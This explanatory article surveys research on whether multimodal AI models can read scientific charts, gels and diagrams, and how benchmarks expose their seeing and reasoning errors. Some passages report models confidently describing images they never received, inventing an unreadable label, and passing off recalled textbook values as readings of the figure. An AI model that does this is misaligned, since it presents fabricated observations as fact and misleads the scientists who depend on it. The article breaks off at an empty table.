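The model can find the largest number in a list, but even on objects where all its counts were right, it named the most common colours from the image only 40.8% of the time. Miscounting therefore doesn't explain most of the failures. The model seems to have answered the ranking question without counting first. Near ties made this risky, because each colour appeared on only about 1.5 blocks on average and one missed or repeated block could easily change the answer.

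The 35.0% shouldn't carry over directly to scientific figures, which are mostly flat. When the team showed the original, untrained Qwen the same blocks as separate flat tiles, it got every count right 52.4% of the time, up from 3.0%. Most of the remaining errors came from calling a single gold tile yellow, and accuracy would have been 89.8% if the two had counted as one colour. Similar hues may therefore be a bigger problem than counting on flat charts. Mukherjee and Ren's results are consistent with this. GPT-4o and o1 correctly named the most or least common colour of dots on simple charts at least 98% of the time, although those questions were multiple-choice and never had a tie for first place.

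The failure to use available readings is more likely to carry over, especially to crowded images such as tissue stained in several colours. The researchers ran the trained model without written reasoning, and it might have counted first if it had reasoned. But four leading models that did reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the colours implied by their own counts only 39.0% of the time. Most of those counts were wrong, so part of the disagreement may come from different mistakes on different attempts.

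A scientist can guard against this by asking the model to list the values first and then rank the treatments from the list. The list also shows near ties. If it has 6.3 for one treatment and 6.1 for another, and the model's readings are typically off by 0.3, the scientist can't tell from the list which ranks higher.

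## Is the weakness in seeing or in reasoning?

Most of the evidence suggests that the weakness is in seeing. Models usually do better when researchers give them the contents of an image as text, and training in a scientific field has improved their answers to text problems more than to problems that include images. But models can also go wrong after seeing correctly. In a November 2026 study, they often wrote down the right reading of an image and then based their answer on a later, wrong one. Longer reasoning without image tools raises scores on many tests, typically by a few points, but it often doesn't correct the initial misreading.

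### Four explanations

Suppose the plot of five treatments shows tumour volume, so a lower curve means a better treatment. Someone asks which treatment is third best on day 14, and the model names the wrong one. The mistake could have arisen in at least four ways:

1. The vision encoder produced nearly the same tokens for heights of 6.3 and 6.1, so the difference was gone before the language part began.
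2. The tokens did distinguish the two curves, but the language part made no use of the difference.
3. The model read all five heights correctly and then sorted them wrongly.
4. The model read and sorted the heights correctly but didn't know that a smaller tumour is the better result.

These explanations make different predictions about what would help:

| Cause | The same data as text | Longer reasoning | An explanation of the field's conventions |
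|---|---|---|---|
| Detail lost in encoding | Yes | No | No |
| Detail encoded but not used | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Faulty reasoning | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Missing knowledge | No | Rarely | Yes |

Giving the model the data as text is the most informative test, but it can't separate the first two causes. To separate them, researchers have to either improve the model's answer without adding visual information or look inside the model. The study of Go boards used the second method and found the right count in the vision encoder's output.

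The VIALS error categories can't settle whether the weakness is in seeing or in reasoning, because they rest on wrong answers alone. A model that never received a detail can give the same wrong number as a model that received it and ignored it.

### The same data as text and as an image

Chemistry and materials science suit this comparison because scientists can often present the same data as a picture or a list of numbers. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi et al., 2025) introduced MaCBench, a test of 1,153 questions about spectra, crystal structures, laboratory equipment and similar material. Some tasks were given in both image and text form, and the average score of the four models tested was higher with text on each of these tasks.

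The gap varied a lot between tasks. One task used X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal by the angles at which it scatters X-rays and produces a plot with a row of peaks. Models were nearly 35% better at giving a peak's position when they received the positions as text. When they had to calculate the volume of a crystal's repeating unit, the gap was only four percentage points. This is probably because the crystal images had the necessary measurements printed on them, whereas finding a peak's position requires reading it off an axis. If so, models had more trouble reading positions than reading images in general.

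The 35% is also an average over four models from 2024, and the weakest one seems to account for most of it. *MaCBench Results* gives each model's score from the image on what appears to be the same task, and on the harder task of ranking the peaks by height:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the highest peak | 100% | 85% | 84% | 30% |
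| Ranking the peaks | 48% | 39% | 20% | 5% |
| Whole test | 69.0% | 60.3% | 57.1% | 39.7% |

Llama accounts for about 70% of the points the four models lost on finding the peak. Claude lost none, so text could not have improved its score on that task. Yet Claude ranked the peaks correctly less than half the time.

Alampara and colleagues see this as a weakness in multi-step reasoning, because accuracy fell in all their comparisons when a task needed more steps. That may be part of the cause, but ranking also requires reading more values, and any of those readings can be slightly off. Sorting is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the model in the coloured-block study almost always ranked correctly when given the true counts as text.

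Other MaCBench failures look less like misreadings. The models matched hand-drawn molecules to the right text notation 80% of the time, so they could read the drawings fairly well. But when asked to name the relationship between two compounds, such as whether one is the mirror image of the other, the models were right only 24% of the time, about 10 points better than guessing. A chemist might answer this by mentally rotating one molecule, which is partly seeing and partly reasoning.

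Newer models do not always score higher on MaCBench than older ones. *MatVerse* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) reported 65.1% for an open model with 35 billion parameters, and 67.2% after further training on materials science. Both scores are slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2024, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than both versions of the open model. These overall scores don't compare performance on text with performance on images, so the gap between the two could be much smaller in current models than it was in 2025.

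### Harder pictures, same question

Researchers can also keep the question fixed and make the picture more complex. *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this with computer-drawn charts that contained no text. A typical task was to identify which of several histograms was skewed to the left. Each chart showed up to nine histograms, either overlaid or in separate panels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily in both layouts as the number of histograms grew, while two computer scientists remained almost perfect.

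This is evidence of a weakness in seeing, since the question never became more complicated. However, some of the decline may come from guessing. Suppose a model recognises the right histogram 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random. It would score 70% with four histograms and 64% with nine, even if it saw them equally well in both cases. On some other chart types, Claude's accuracy levelled off instead of continuing to fall.

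The main ChartMuseum test has 1,162 questions about 928 real charts from 184 websites. Thirteen computer scientists wrote the questions without help from a language model. They labelled each question by whether a reader would answer it mainly from printed text, mainly by visual comparison, or in some other way.

To check that the test required looking at the charts, Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out all the text printed on each chart without knowing the question, then answer from that text alone. It got 15.2% right, compared with 61.3% when given the chart. On the older ChartQA test, it got 74.1% from the text and 87.4% from the chart, so a high score there required much less visual skill.

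The 2025 results, including later ones from the *ChartMuseum Leaderboard*, show a large and consistent gap:

| | Mainly text | Mainly visual | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6% | 50.6% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 53.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 88.6% | 53.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 89.4% | 52.6% | 63.3% |
| People | – | 98.2% | 93.0% |

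People answered 56 of 57 visual questions correctly, so these questions weren't simply harder for everyone. Tang and colleagues also examined 50 wrong answers each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding questions that were mainly about text. Only 6% of Claude's errors and 2% of Gemini's involved a mistake in textual reasoning, such as bad arithmetic or a misunderstood question.

Another 16% of Claude's errors came from a poor choice of method. The model either gave up or tried to estimate exact values, sometimes ones that even a person couldn't have read, instead of comparing two shapes by eye. Better perception would not necessarily fix this, because the model would also have to choose visual comparison when a question doesn't call for numbers.

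These scores are now out of date. By July 2026, according to Surge AI, the best model scored 86% on ChartMuseum without tools. The human score is 93%, but that comes from a majority vote of three people on each of 100 questions. Individually, the six participants scored between 76% and 96%, averaging about 91%. They had also written questions for the same test, so they knew its style. The best model may therefore be only about five points behind a careful person working alone.

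A model can have a high overall score and still be weak on visual questions. *Chartographer* (2026) altered charts from ChartMuseum and retested models on questions they had answered correctly for the original charts. GPT-5.4 scored 85% on text questions but only 51% on visual ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% and 52%. Success on the original visual questions evidently did not carry over reliably to the altered charts, at least for models from early 2026.

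### Does training in the field help?

If missing knowledge were the main problem, a model trained in a field should do much better on that field's images. Zhu and colleagues trained their model on about 150,000 examples from materials science, four-fifths of them with images. On college-level problems, its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.3% on text-only questions but stayed at about 50% on questions with images.

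The training raised the model's MaCBench scores by about 20 points on hand-drawn molecules and on laboratory equipment, although these gains may be overstated because the team had used MaCBench's images to search for similar training material. Accuracy stayed near 20% on images from atomic force microscopes, which map a surface by moving a fine tip across it. Alampara and colleagues had found that models often failed to measure widths and lengths, even with a clear legend. The training seems to have taught the model to recognise more kinds of object but not to measure them.

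Knowledge may matter more for weaker models. Alampara and colleagues found that most of the four models they tested did better on several kinds of data when the question included step-by-step instructions for interpreting the data, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, did not. Replacing technical terms with plainer wording also raised average scores on some tasks, so models sometimes failed because of the question's wording rather than the image.

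A life-science test shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In June 2026, Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, presented 750 research tasks written by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and industry experience. The table gives the share of tasks that two OpenAI models passed. GPT-Rosalind is specialised for the life sciences, while GPT-5.5 is a general model:

| | Text-only tasks | Tasks with attached files or web links |
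|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-Rosalind | 45.1% | 28.1% |
| Difference | 15.2 points | 6.2 points |

The specialised model's advantage was more than twice as large on text-only tasks as on tasks with files. This would make sense if reading the files held it back more than missing knowledge did.

But the comparison is much weaker evidence than MaCBench's, because the two columns contain different tasks. Scientists may attach files mainly to their more complicated problems. The files include spreadsheets, genetic sequences and long documents as well as images, so a model could fail without misreading an image.

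Marking could also explain part of the difference. A model passes a task by earning at least 70% of the available points, and OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) notes that stricter marking may lower scores on tasks with exact answers. GPT-Rosalind passed 14.8% of tasks that required a number. If half the tasks with files were numerical and none of the text-only tasks were, a model that passed 15% of numerical tasks and 45% of all others, with or without files, would pass 30% of the tasks with files and 45% of the text-only tasks. That is close to the real gap, even though this model has no weakness in reading files. The actual split of numerical tasks is surely less extreme. A fair test would give the model each task twice, once with the file and once with its contents written out.

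### How much longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning can raise scores on figures. Surge AI ran 12 models on the Chartography test without tools, at both their default and a higher reasoning setting. Eleven improved at the higher setting, and the twelfth, Grok 4.5, lost 0.6 points. The median change was 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 more than doubled its score, from 14.1% to 29.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna went from 21.4% to 31.4%.

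Reasoning probably contributes more than these gains suggest, because many models already reason at their default setting. In the dot-counting tests, GPT-5 mini did much worse with reasoning switched off. A model that goes through dots or curves one at a time may extract details that it would miss if it had to answer immediately. This is why, in the table of predictions, longer reasoning can sometimes help with detail that is encoded but unused.

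GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.5 points at its highest reasoning setting, and the newer GPT-6 Astra later scored 26 points higher still. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining errors weren't mainly due to too little reasoning time. The comparison doesn't identify what caused the newer model's gain, because OpenAI could have improved its vision, its reasoning or both.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, looked more closely at where reasoning helps. They asked 14 models that don't normally reason at length to answer 12 kinds of question in two ways, either directly or after writing out their steps. The average effect depended on the task:

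| Task | Change with written steps |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1% |
| Comparing several images | +4.9% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Locating an object | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

Writing out steps helped when the model had to work something out after reading the image, but on average it hurt performance when the answer was mostly a matter of looking. The loss on counting doesn't contradict the result for GPT-5 mini, which its developers trained to reason. Most of the models Jin and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and such a model may write out steps when asked without using them to keep track of objects.

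To test whether models are weaker at seeing or at reasoning, researchers split mathematical and logical problems into smaller questions. Some required the image, such as whether two shapes were similar, and others needed only text, such as solving an equation. Models did about 20% better on the text questions. Their scores on the visual questions also predicted how they did on the whole problems more accurately than their scores on the text questions did.

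Some of that 20% gap may come from errors in the smaller questions, which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote. A manual check found faults in 7% of the mathematical questions and 11.5% of the logical ones. If half of each type were visual and all the faults were in that half, 14% of the visual mathematical questions and 23% of the visual logical ones would be faulty, enough to produce much of the gap. The faults are unlikely to be that concentrated, but o4-mini could easily have made more mistakes when writing questions about images than about equations.

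Jin and colleagues also divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model questioned itself. Doubts about the logic became more common until about halfway through and then less common, while doubts about the image became less common from the start. When they covered an essential part of the image, models expressed more doubt of both kinds but still rarely declined to answer.

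On some visual tasks, models solve few problems even at the highest reasoning settings. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems, some of which involve counting the connected regions in an image, while three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85 without the image, so the image added only seven correct answers. These problems are far from typical scientific figures, but they show that extra reasoning can add little when a task depends on careful scanning.

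### When a model contradicts its own reading

*Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model rereads a figure several times, its later readings generally don't correct earlier ones. The team collected the reasoning of four open models on questions about counting, spatial relations and fine details, then extracted every statement about what the image showed. Human annotators compared these statements with the images.

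In 42% of cases, the model made two incompatible statements about the same thing without withdrawing either. Later statements were no more accurate than earlier ones. From one look to the next, a correct reading became wrong 4.2% of the time, and a wrong one became correct 4.0% of the time.

The models usually followed whichever reading came last. When a correct statement came first and a wrong one later, the final answer agreed with the wrong one 68.9% of the time. Perhaps the model already preferred that answer and the later statement merely reflected this. To rule this out, Ma and colleagues took one correct and one wrong statement from a model's own reasoning, added both to the end in either order, and let the model finish:

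| Last statements before the answer | Correct answers | With a hint about the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then wrong | 20.9% | 66.6% |
| Wrong, then correct | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Correct, then irrelevant | 89.4% | – |
| Wrong, then irrelevant | 13.9% | – |

Reordering the statements was enough to change accuracy by 62 points. Forgetting doesn't explain this, because the earlier statement still determined the answer when an irrelevant one followed it.

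The hint identified what the model's statements disagreed about but not which one was right. It more than tripled accuracy when the wrong statement came last and lowered it by only one point when the correct one came last. The image was the same and the hint added no subject knowledge, so neither lost visual detail nor missing knowledge can explain the errors it fixed, in which the model had the right reading but failed to use it.

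According to the published percentages, in about 11% of all cases a model first stated the correct reading, then gave an answer that matched a later, wrong reading. The four models got roughly 37% of questions wrong on average, so this pattern would account for about three in ten of their errors. In many of the rest, the model may never have read the figure correctly.

The tests used mostly everyday images and fairly small models, so the share could be quite different for a leading model reading a gel. But the same thing could easily happen with a chart. A model might read the orange curve as 6.3, look again and write 6.0, and then rank the treatments by the second number.

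A scientist who can see the reasoning could look for two statements that contradict each other and ask the model about the curve they describe. A general request to check again works less well. When Ma and colleagues made that request after every answer, accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points where the model had contradicted itself and fell by 1 to 3 points where it hadn't. When they used software to find the contradiction and named it in the request, accuracy on the contradictory cases rose by an average of 8.4 points.

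## Do models answer from the figure or from what they already know?

Models do both, and a score doesn't show how much each contributes. In a 2026 test, the best model answered 67.7% of questions correctly with the figures and 49.4% with only the captions. Models also recall textbook values instead of reading them off a diagram, and many invent an answer when a label is too blurred to read. Using background knowledge is reasonable, since scientists do it too, but it becomes a problem when a model reports what it expected as what the figure shows.

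### How a model can be right without looking

Suppose someone shows a model a plot of tumour volume and asks how much treatment C slows tumour growth. The question implies that C works. The same information may be in the caption, and the model may have learned from the literature that C is effective. The model could therefore describe the main result correctly without reading the curves.

In *DISSECT*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) removed the images from school-level science questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 24.3% in chemistry, but only from 78.3% to 51.2% in biology. One biology question asks which chamber of the heart receives deoxygenated blood, and a student can answer that without the diagram. The team had checked by hand that every question needed its image, so questions that don't are evidently easy to miss.

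A set of questions can also contain patterns that no reader would notice. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. Without access to the X-rays, the model outscored the leading multimodal models on new questions from the same test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

These shortcuts can let a model that ignores the figures outscore one that reads them. Suppose 90 of the 100 figures in a test show the result a specialist would expect. A model that always gives the expected result without looking scores 90%, so it ranks above a model that reads every figure with 88% accuracy. But on the ten surprising figures, which may well be the ones a scientist most needs help with, the first model gets none right and the second gets about nine.

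### Captions in place of images

*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can answer from captions alone. Its 235 questions cover papers in biology, chemistry, physics and computer science. Each question requires a conclusion based on several observations, and the figures have nine panels on average. Models answer in their own words, and Gemini 3.5 Flash judges whether the conclusion matches the reference. It agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample.

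In the caption-only condition, a model received the question and the captions of all the paper's figures and tables, but no images or main text:

| Model | With figures | Captions only | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 49.4% | −18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9% | 42.1% | −12.8 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 50.6% | 48.5% | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 25.1% | −25.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.5% | 46.0% | +0.5 |
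| GLM-5V Turbo | 41.3% | 37.0% | −4.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 31.5% | 25.1% | −6.4 |
| Intern-S2 | 26.8% | 36.6% | +9.8 |

With only the captions, question wording and its background knowledge, GPT-5.5 answered 49.4% of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues didn't test the questions without the captions, so it's unclear which of these sources matters most. Journal captions often state the main finding. Some conclusions may also have been in the models' training data, since 107 of the questions come from papers dated 2025 or earlier.

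GPT-5.5 may still use the figures on the roughly half of questions it can answer from captions alone. For example, it may read from a curve the same increase that the caption describes. The figures made the difference on at least 18.3% of questions, the gap between its scores with and without them. If it got quite different questions right in the two conditions, the share could be as high as 50.6%, every question it missed with captions alone.

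Kimi K2.7's and MiniMax-M3's scores barely changed, but that doesn't prove they ignore figures. The condition with figures apparently didn't include all the captions, so the test replaces one source of information with another. The two models may get about as much information from the captions as from the images. Intern-S2 did better with captions, as one would expect of a model that reads images poorly. Gemini's large drop may partly reflect caution, because declining to draw a conclusion counts as wrong.

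Removing the figures hurt the models' explanations more than their conclusions. Average accuracy fell by about a sixth, from 46.1% to 38.7%, while the share of required observations stated in the answers fell by about half, from 51.1% to 26.5%. When Li and colleagues kept the figures and added the required observations as text, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose to 86.8%, so the model had been getting only part of the information in the figures.

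Even when GPT-5.5 was given the figures, about 24 of its 159 correct answers stated fewer than a fifth of the required observations. The model may have remembered or guessed some of these conclusions, but a short answer can also omit observations that the model did read from the figure. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone can't show whether a model relied on the text when it also had the image.

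### Microscope questions without the microscope image

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six existing tests without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. One of the six was MicroVQA, the multiple-choice test on microscope images:

| | With images | Without images | With images, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
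| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

Guessing among five options would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8%, which is what it would get if it knew about 30% of the answers from the text and guessed the rest. The same calculation gives about 15% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it seems to have depended less on the text than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

For the last column, the team dropped every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image. On the remaining 240 of 1,042 questions, the models scored about as well as guessing. That result may understate how well they read figures, because the filter is severe. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so many of the discarded questions probably did need the image. The filter also removes easy questions and keeps those whose wording points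 to a wrong answer.

*See2Think* (2026) uses a filter that is less sensitive to luck. It drops a question only if a model answers it correctly from a written description of the image in at least three of five tries, which random guessing would achieve on about 6% of five-option questions. However, a model with access to the image writes the description, so the filter also removes questions that require looking at the image if the relevant details can be put into words.

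### Textbook values and familiar charts

Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) designed *MaterialFigBENCH* to stop models from relying on memory. They took 137 materials science problems from textbooks, redrew the figures and in most cases replaced the names of real materials with made-up ones. In tests in August and September 2025, GPT-5 solved 58% of the problems.

The disguise often failed for steel. One problem describes 2.5 kg of hot iron containing 0.65% of a "hypothetical element X" and asks how much of the iron turns into pearlite, a layered structure found in steel, when it cools below 727°C. The solver is supposed to read two compositions from a phase diagram, which shows the forms a material takes at each temperature and composition.

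Every version of ChatGPT tested solved this problem without using the diagram. The models guessed that X was carbon and recalled the two compositions, 0.022% and 0.76%. The rest is arithmetic:

2.5 × (0.65 − 0.022) / (0.76 − 0.022) = 2.13 kg

When Yoshitake and colleagues printed slightly different compositions on a diagram, the models still used the printed values rather than the ones they had memorized. But reading a printed number is much easier than reading a position on an axis, and the change was small. With the altered values, 0.0218% and 0.77%, the answer to the pearlite problem would be 2.10 kg, which is close enough to the original answer that a marker who allowed a 2% error couldn't tell whether a model had read the values or recalled them.

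Memory does not help when the figure shows something less standard. In one problem, the solver has to work out the activation energy of a diffusion process from the slope of a line. Without the figure, OpenAI's o1 gave a "typical" value of 140 kJ per mole, but the accepted range was 185.7 to 198.5. GPT-5 usually replied that it couldn't see the missing figures, but on one steel problem all its replies referred to figures it had never received.

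Yoshitake and colleagues say that models relied on memory in a considerable number of cases, but they don't give a count. Part of their evidence is that every model failed a question about silicon but solved the matching one about germanium from the same graph. However, the silicon curve may just have been harder to read.

*Chartographer* altered charts that models had already read correctly, which gives a rough idea of how often they repeat an old answer. On altered CharXiv charts, the leading companies' models gave the right new answer 72.6% of the time, a different wrong answer 21.4% of the time and the old answer 6.0% of the time. On altered ChartMuseum charts, these models repeated the old answer 9.4% of the time.

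Repeated answers therefore made up only about a fifth of the errors on both tests, and some of those were probably ordinary misreadings. One case does look like memory. A chart showed how many years of life people spend on various activities, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered that watching television took the most time among the "time wasters". After the data changed, it gave the same answer, with a description that fitted the original chart better than the new one.

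### Blurred labels and misleading questions

A figure may also lack the information a question asks for. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* tested this in 2026 on bar, line and pie charts from papers. It used six kinds of probe:

- **Absent element.** The question mentions something that isn't in the chart, such as a benchmark line.
- **False value.** The question builds on a wrong number, such as 20 where the chart shows 14.
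- **Unanswerable.** The question asks for something the chart doesn't report, such as statistical significance.
- **Misleading caption.** The model describes a chart whose caption contains two or three false claims.
- **Unreadable label.** The question asks about a blurred label that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart.
- **Inferable label.** The question asks about a blurred label that a reader can work out, such as a missing number on an evenly spaced axis.

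For the first three, a model earns 1 point for rejecting the premise or saying the chart doesn't give the answer, half a point for hedging and nothing for accepting the premise. The caption score is the share of false claims on which the model's description agreed with the chart rather than the claim, excluding claims the description didn't address. The study calls these four measures "resistance". "Admittance" is how often the model acknowledged it couldn't read a label, and "inductance" is how often its answer for an inferable label was correct.

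| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent element | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| False value | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Unanswerable | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Misleading caption | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Unreadable label (admittance) | 71% | 8% | 19% | 15% |
| Inferable label (inductance) | 66% | 59% | 34% | 29% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored similarly on ordinary questions about the same charts (78.4% and 81.0%), but behaved very differently when they couldn't read a label. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of these cases. In one chart, the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which didn't appear in the figure.

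GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on unanswerable questions but acknowledged that a label was unreadable only 8% of the time when asked about it directly. The instructions probably explain part of this gap. For absent elements, false values and unanswerable questions, the prompt told models to say clearly if something wasn't in the figure. The questions about blurred labels included no such instruction. Being asked a direct question also seems to make GPT-5.2 more likely to give an answer, since it acknowledged the unreadable label 23% of the time when it only had to describe the chart.

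GPT-4o wrote the probes and judged the replies, which could have favoured some models. But when the team retested three models on 50 of the charts, using new resistance probes written by Mistral Large 3, the models ranked in the same order. The results may not hold for heat maps or gels, which the study didn't include, or for newer models.

Models can be just as confident when there is no image. Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images they never supplied. On average, the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered more than 60% of the questions by describing the missing image without expressing any doubt. A scientist whose upload fails could therefore receive a detailed reading of a gel image that the model never received.

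### When background knowledge helps

Experts also use background knowledge when they read figures. A biologist knows that the GAPDH band on a blot is a loading control, and an engineer knows what to do when a riprap curve doesn't extend far enough. The same ability helps with inferable labels. A model without any background knowledge would read scientific figures very poorly.

Prior knowledge is part of the skill of reading a figure when it tells a reader where to look, what a mark means or which reading to check again. It leads to error when it replaces the reading and the reader doesn't say so. A model can acceptably answer "the label is unreadable, but it is probably 40 because the axis runs in steps of 20", since it says that it inferred the value.

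Suppose a plot shows these tumour volumes on day 14 for three doses of a drug:

| | Expected order (1 = smallest) | Plotted volume |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 4 | 9.0 |
| Low dose | 3 | 6.3 |
| Medium dose | 2 | 4.0 |
| High dose | 1 | 6.1 |

Suppose a plot shows that the medium dose of a drug left the smallest tumours. Asked which dose did so, a model that relies on the usual pattern would answer with the high dose, and this would sound convincing because higher doses usually work better. An expert would answer with the medium dose, note that the result is surprising, and perhaps suggest checking for swapped labels or a very small group of animals.

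How much weight the expectation deserves depends on how clear the figure is. Suppose a reader is 95% sure beforehand that the high-dose curve lies below the medium-dose curve, which is odds of 19 to 1. The reader then finds it above by a distance d, and each reading has a typical error s. If the two curves are d apart whichever is lower, the odds that the expected order is still the true one are

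19 / e^((d/s)²)

With an error of 0.3, the chance falls quickly as the gap grows:

| High dose reads above medium dose by | Chance that the plot really shows the expected order |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 0.03% |

The gap in the example is 2.1, which is large enough that the reader should trust the figure over even a very strong expectation. If the gap were 0.2, a misreading would be the more likely explanation for the mismatch, and the reader should enlarge the figure and look again. If the curves were still too close to separate, the reader should say that the plot doesn't show their order and offer the expected order as a guess.

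A scientist can check for this kind of guessing by asking the same question in a new conversation without the image. If the model still answers "the high dose" and describes the curves, its original answer may also have come from expectation. A matching answer doesn't prove this, since the figure may show the expected result, but it is a good reason to ask the model for the four volumes and compare them with the plot.

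## How much do cropping, zooming and measuring help?

Image tools help a lot when a question needs a precise reading. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 answered 29.6% of the Chartography questions correctly without tools and 83.0% with them. On VIALS in August, tools raised average accuracy by 14 to 43 points for six models, but a seventh did worse with them. The model still has to choose what to measure, and even a pixel-accurate measurement of the wrong mark can give the wrong answer.

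### What image tools do

Scale AI's *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, a test of how models use image tools, distinguishes thinking "about images" from thinking "with images". A model thinking about images works only from the picture it was given. A model thinking with images writes commands that crop, edit or enhance the picture, gets back text or a new image, and decides what to do next. A harness is the software that runs these commands and returns the results.

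| Operation | What it gives the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging a region | More image tokens for a small area | The crop leaves out the legend or axis |
| Drawing guide lines | A check on whether a mark lies above or below a tick | The line starts from the wrong tick |
| Measuring pixels | A position, length or darkness as a number | The model measures the wrong mark |
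| Isolating a colour | One curve or stain without the others | Two hues are nearly the same |
| Interpolating | A value calculated from a position | The model treats a logarithmic axis as an even one |

Enlarging an image can help even when the file holds no further detail. One VIALS image is only 412 by 409 pixels, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 patches at OpenAI's patch size of 32 pixels. Making it four times as wide and four times as tall produces 52 × 52 = 2,704 patches, which gives the model 16 times as many tokens to represent the same information.

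Measuring works differently, because a program reads the pixels directly and doesn't rely on the vision encoder. Take the plot of five treatments, whose axis runs from 0 to 12 over 600 pixels. Suppose the 0 mark is 700 pixels from the top of the image and the 12 mark is 100. A program can keep only the orange pixels at day 14, average their distance y from the top, and convert it:

value = 12 × (700 − y) / (700 − 100)

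If y is 385, the value is 6.3, and the next curve, at 395, has a value of 6.1. An error of one pixel changes either value by only 0.02, so the program would almost never reverse the order of the two curves. A model reading by eye with a typical error of 0.3 would reverse them about a third of the time. The program can also use the original file, so shrinking the image doesn't affect the measurement.

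### Measuring the wrong mark

*VIALS-AA* (2026), a version of VIALS in which models have tools, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. It includes records of how three models handled the same gel. The models had to read the molecular-weight range of protein spot 22 from the vertical axis. The correct answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa, a unit of molecular mass).

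GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it four times, looked again and gave the right answer in six turns, without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It enlarged the area around the spot, raised the contrast, drew reference lines and calculated the weight at several heights:

| What Claude measured | Pixels from the top | Weight | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The printed "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 kDa | 50–70 kDa |
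| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa | 40–50 kDa |
| Centre of the faint spot | 172.0 | 48.7 kDa | 40–50 kDa |
| Lower edge of the spot | 174.0 | 48.1 kDa | 40–50 kDa |

Claude assumed that the logarithm of the weight changes evenly between two marks on the scale, a standard approximation for gels. Its results imply that the 50 kDa mark is about 167.5 pixels from the top and the 40 kDa mark about 205. The weight at a height y between them is then

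weight = 50 × (40/50)^((y − 167.5) / (205 − 167.5))

At the centre of the spot, y is 172, so the exponent is 0.12 and the weight is 48.7 kDa. Linear interpolation would give 48.8 kDa, so the choice of formula hardly matters here. An error of one pixel changes the result by about 0.3 kDa, but measuring the label instead of the spot changes it by 4.3 kDa and puts the answer in the wrong range.

Grok 4.7 appears to have made this mistake. It took 27 turns, viewed 20 images and answered 50 to 70 kDa. In its last annotated picture, it marked the label and the tip of the arrow, and in its answer it cited the label and the line leading from it. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok based the range on these annotations rather than on the protein spot. Grok may have missed the faint spot, or it may have treated the label's position as indicating the weight. More precise measurement would not have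 corrected either error.

Perception errors were also common among older models with tools. Scale AI attributed 71% to 82% of three models' mistakes on its own test to visual perception, a broad category that included failures to identify, interpret or extract information from an image.

### From under 17% to 64% on VIALS

The best VIALS-AA score on 6 November 2026 was 64%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. The score is pass^3, so the model was right in all three attempts on 103 of the 161 tasks. In August, the best pass^3 on the same tasks was under 17%. Several things changed between the two tests, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and the original VIALS paper show:

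| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
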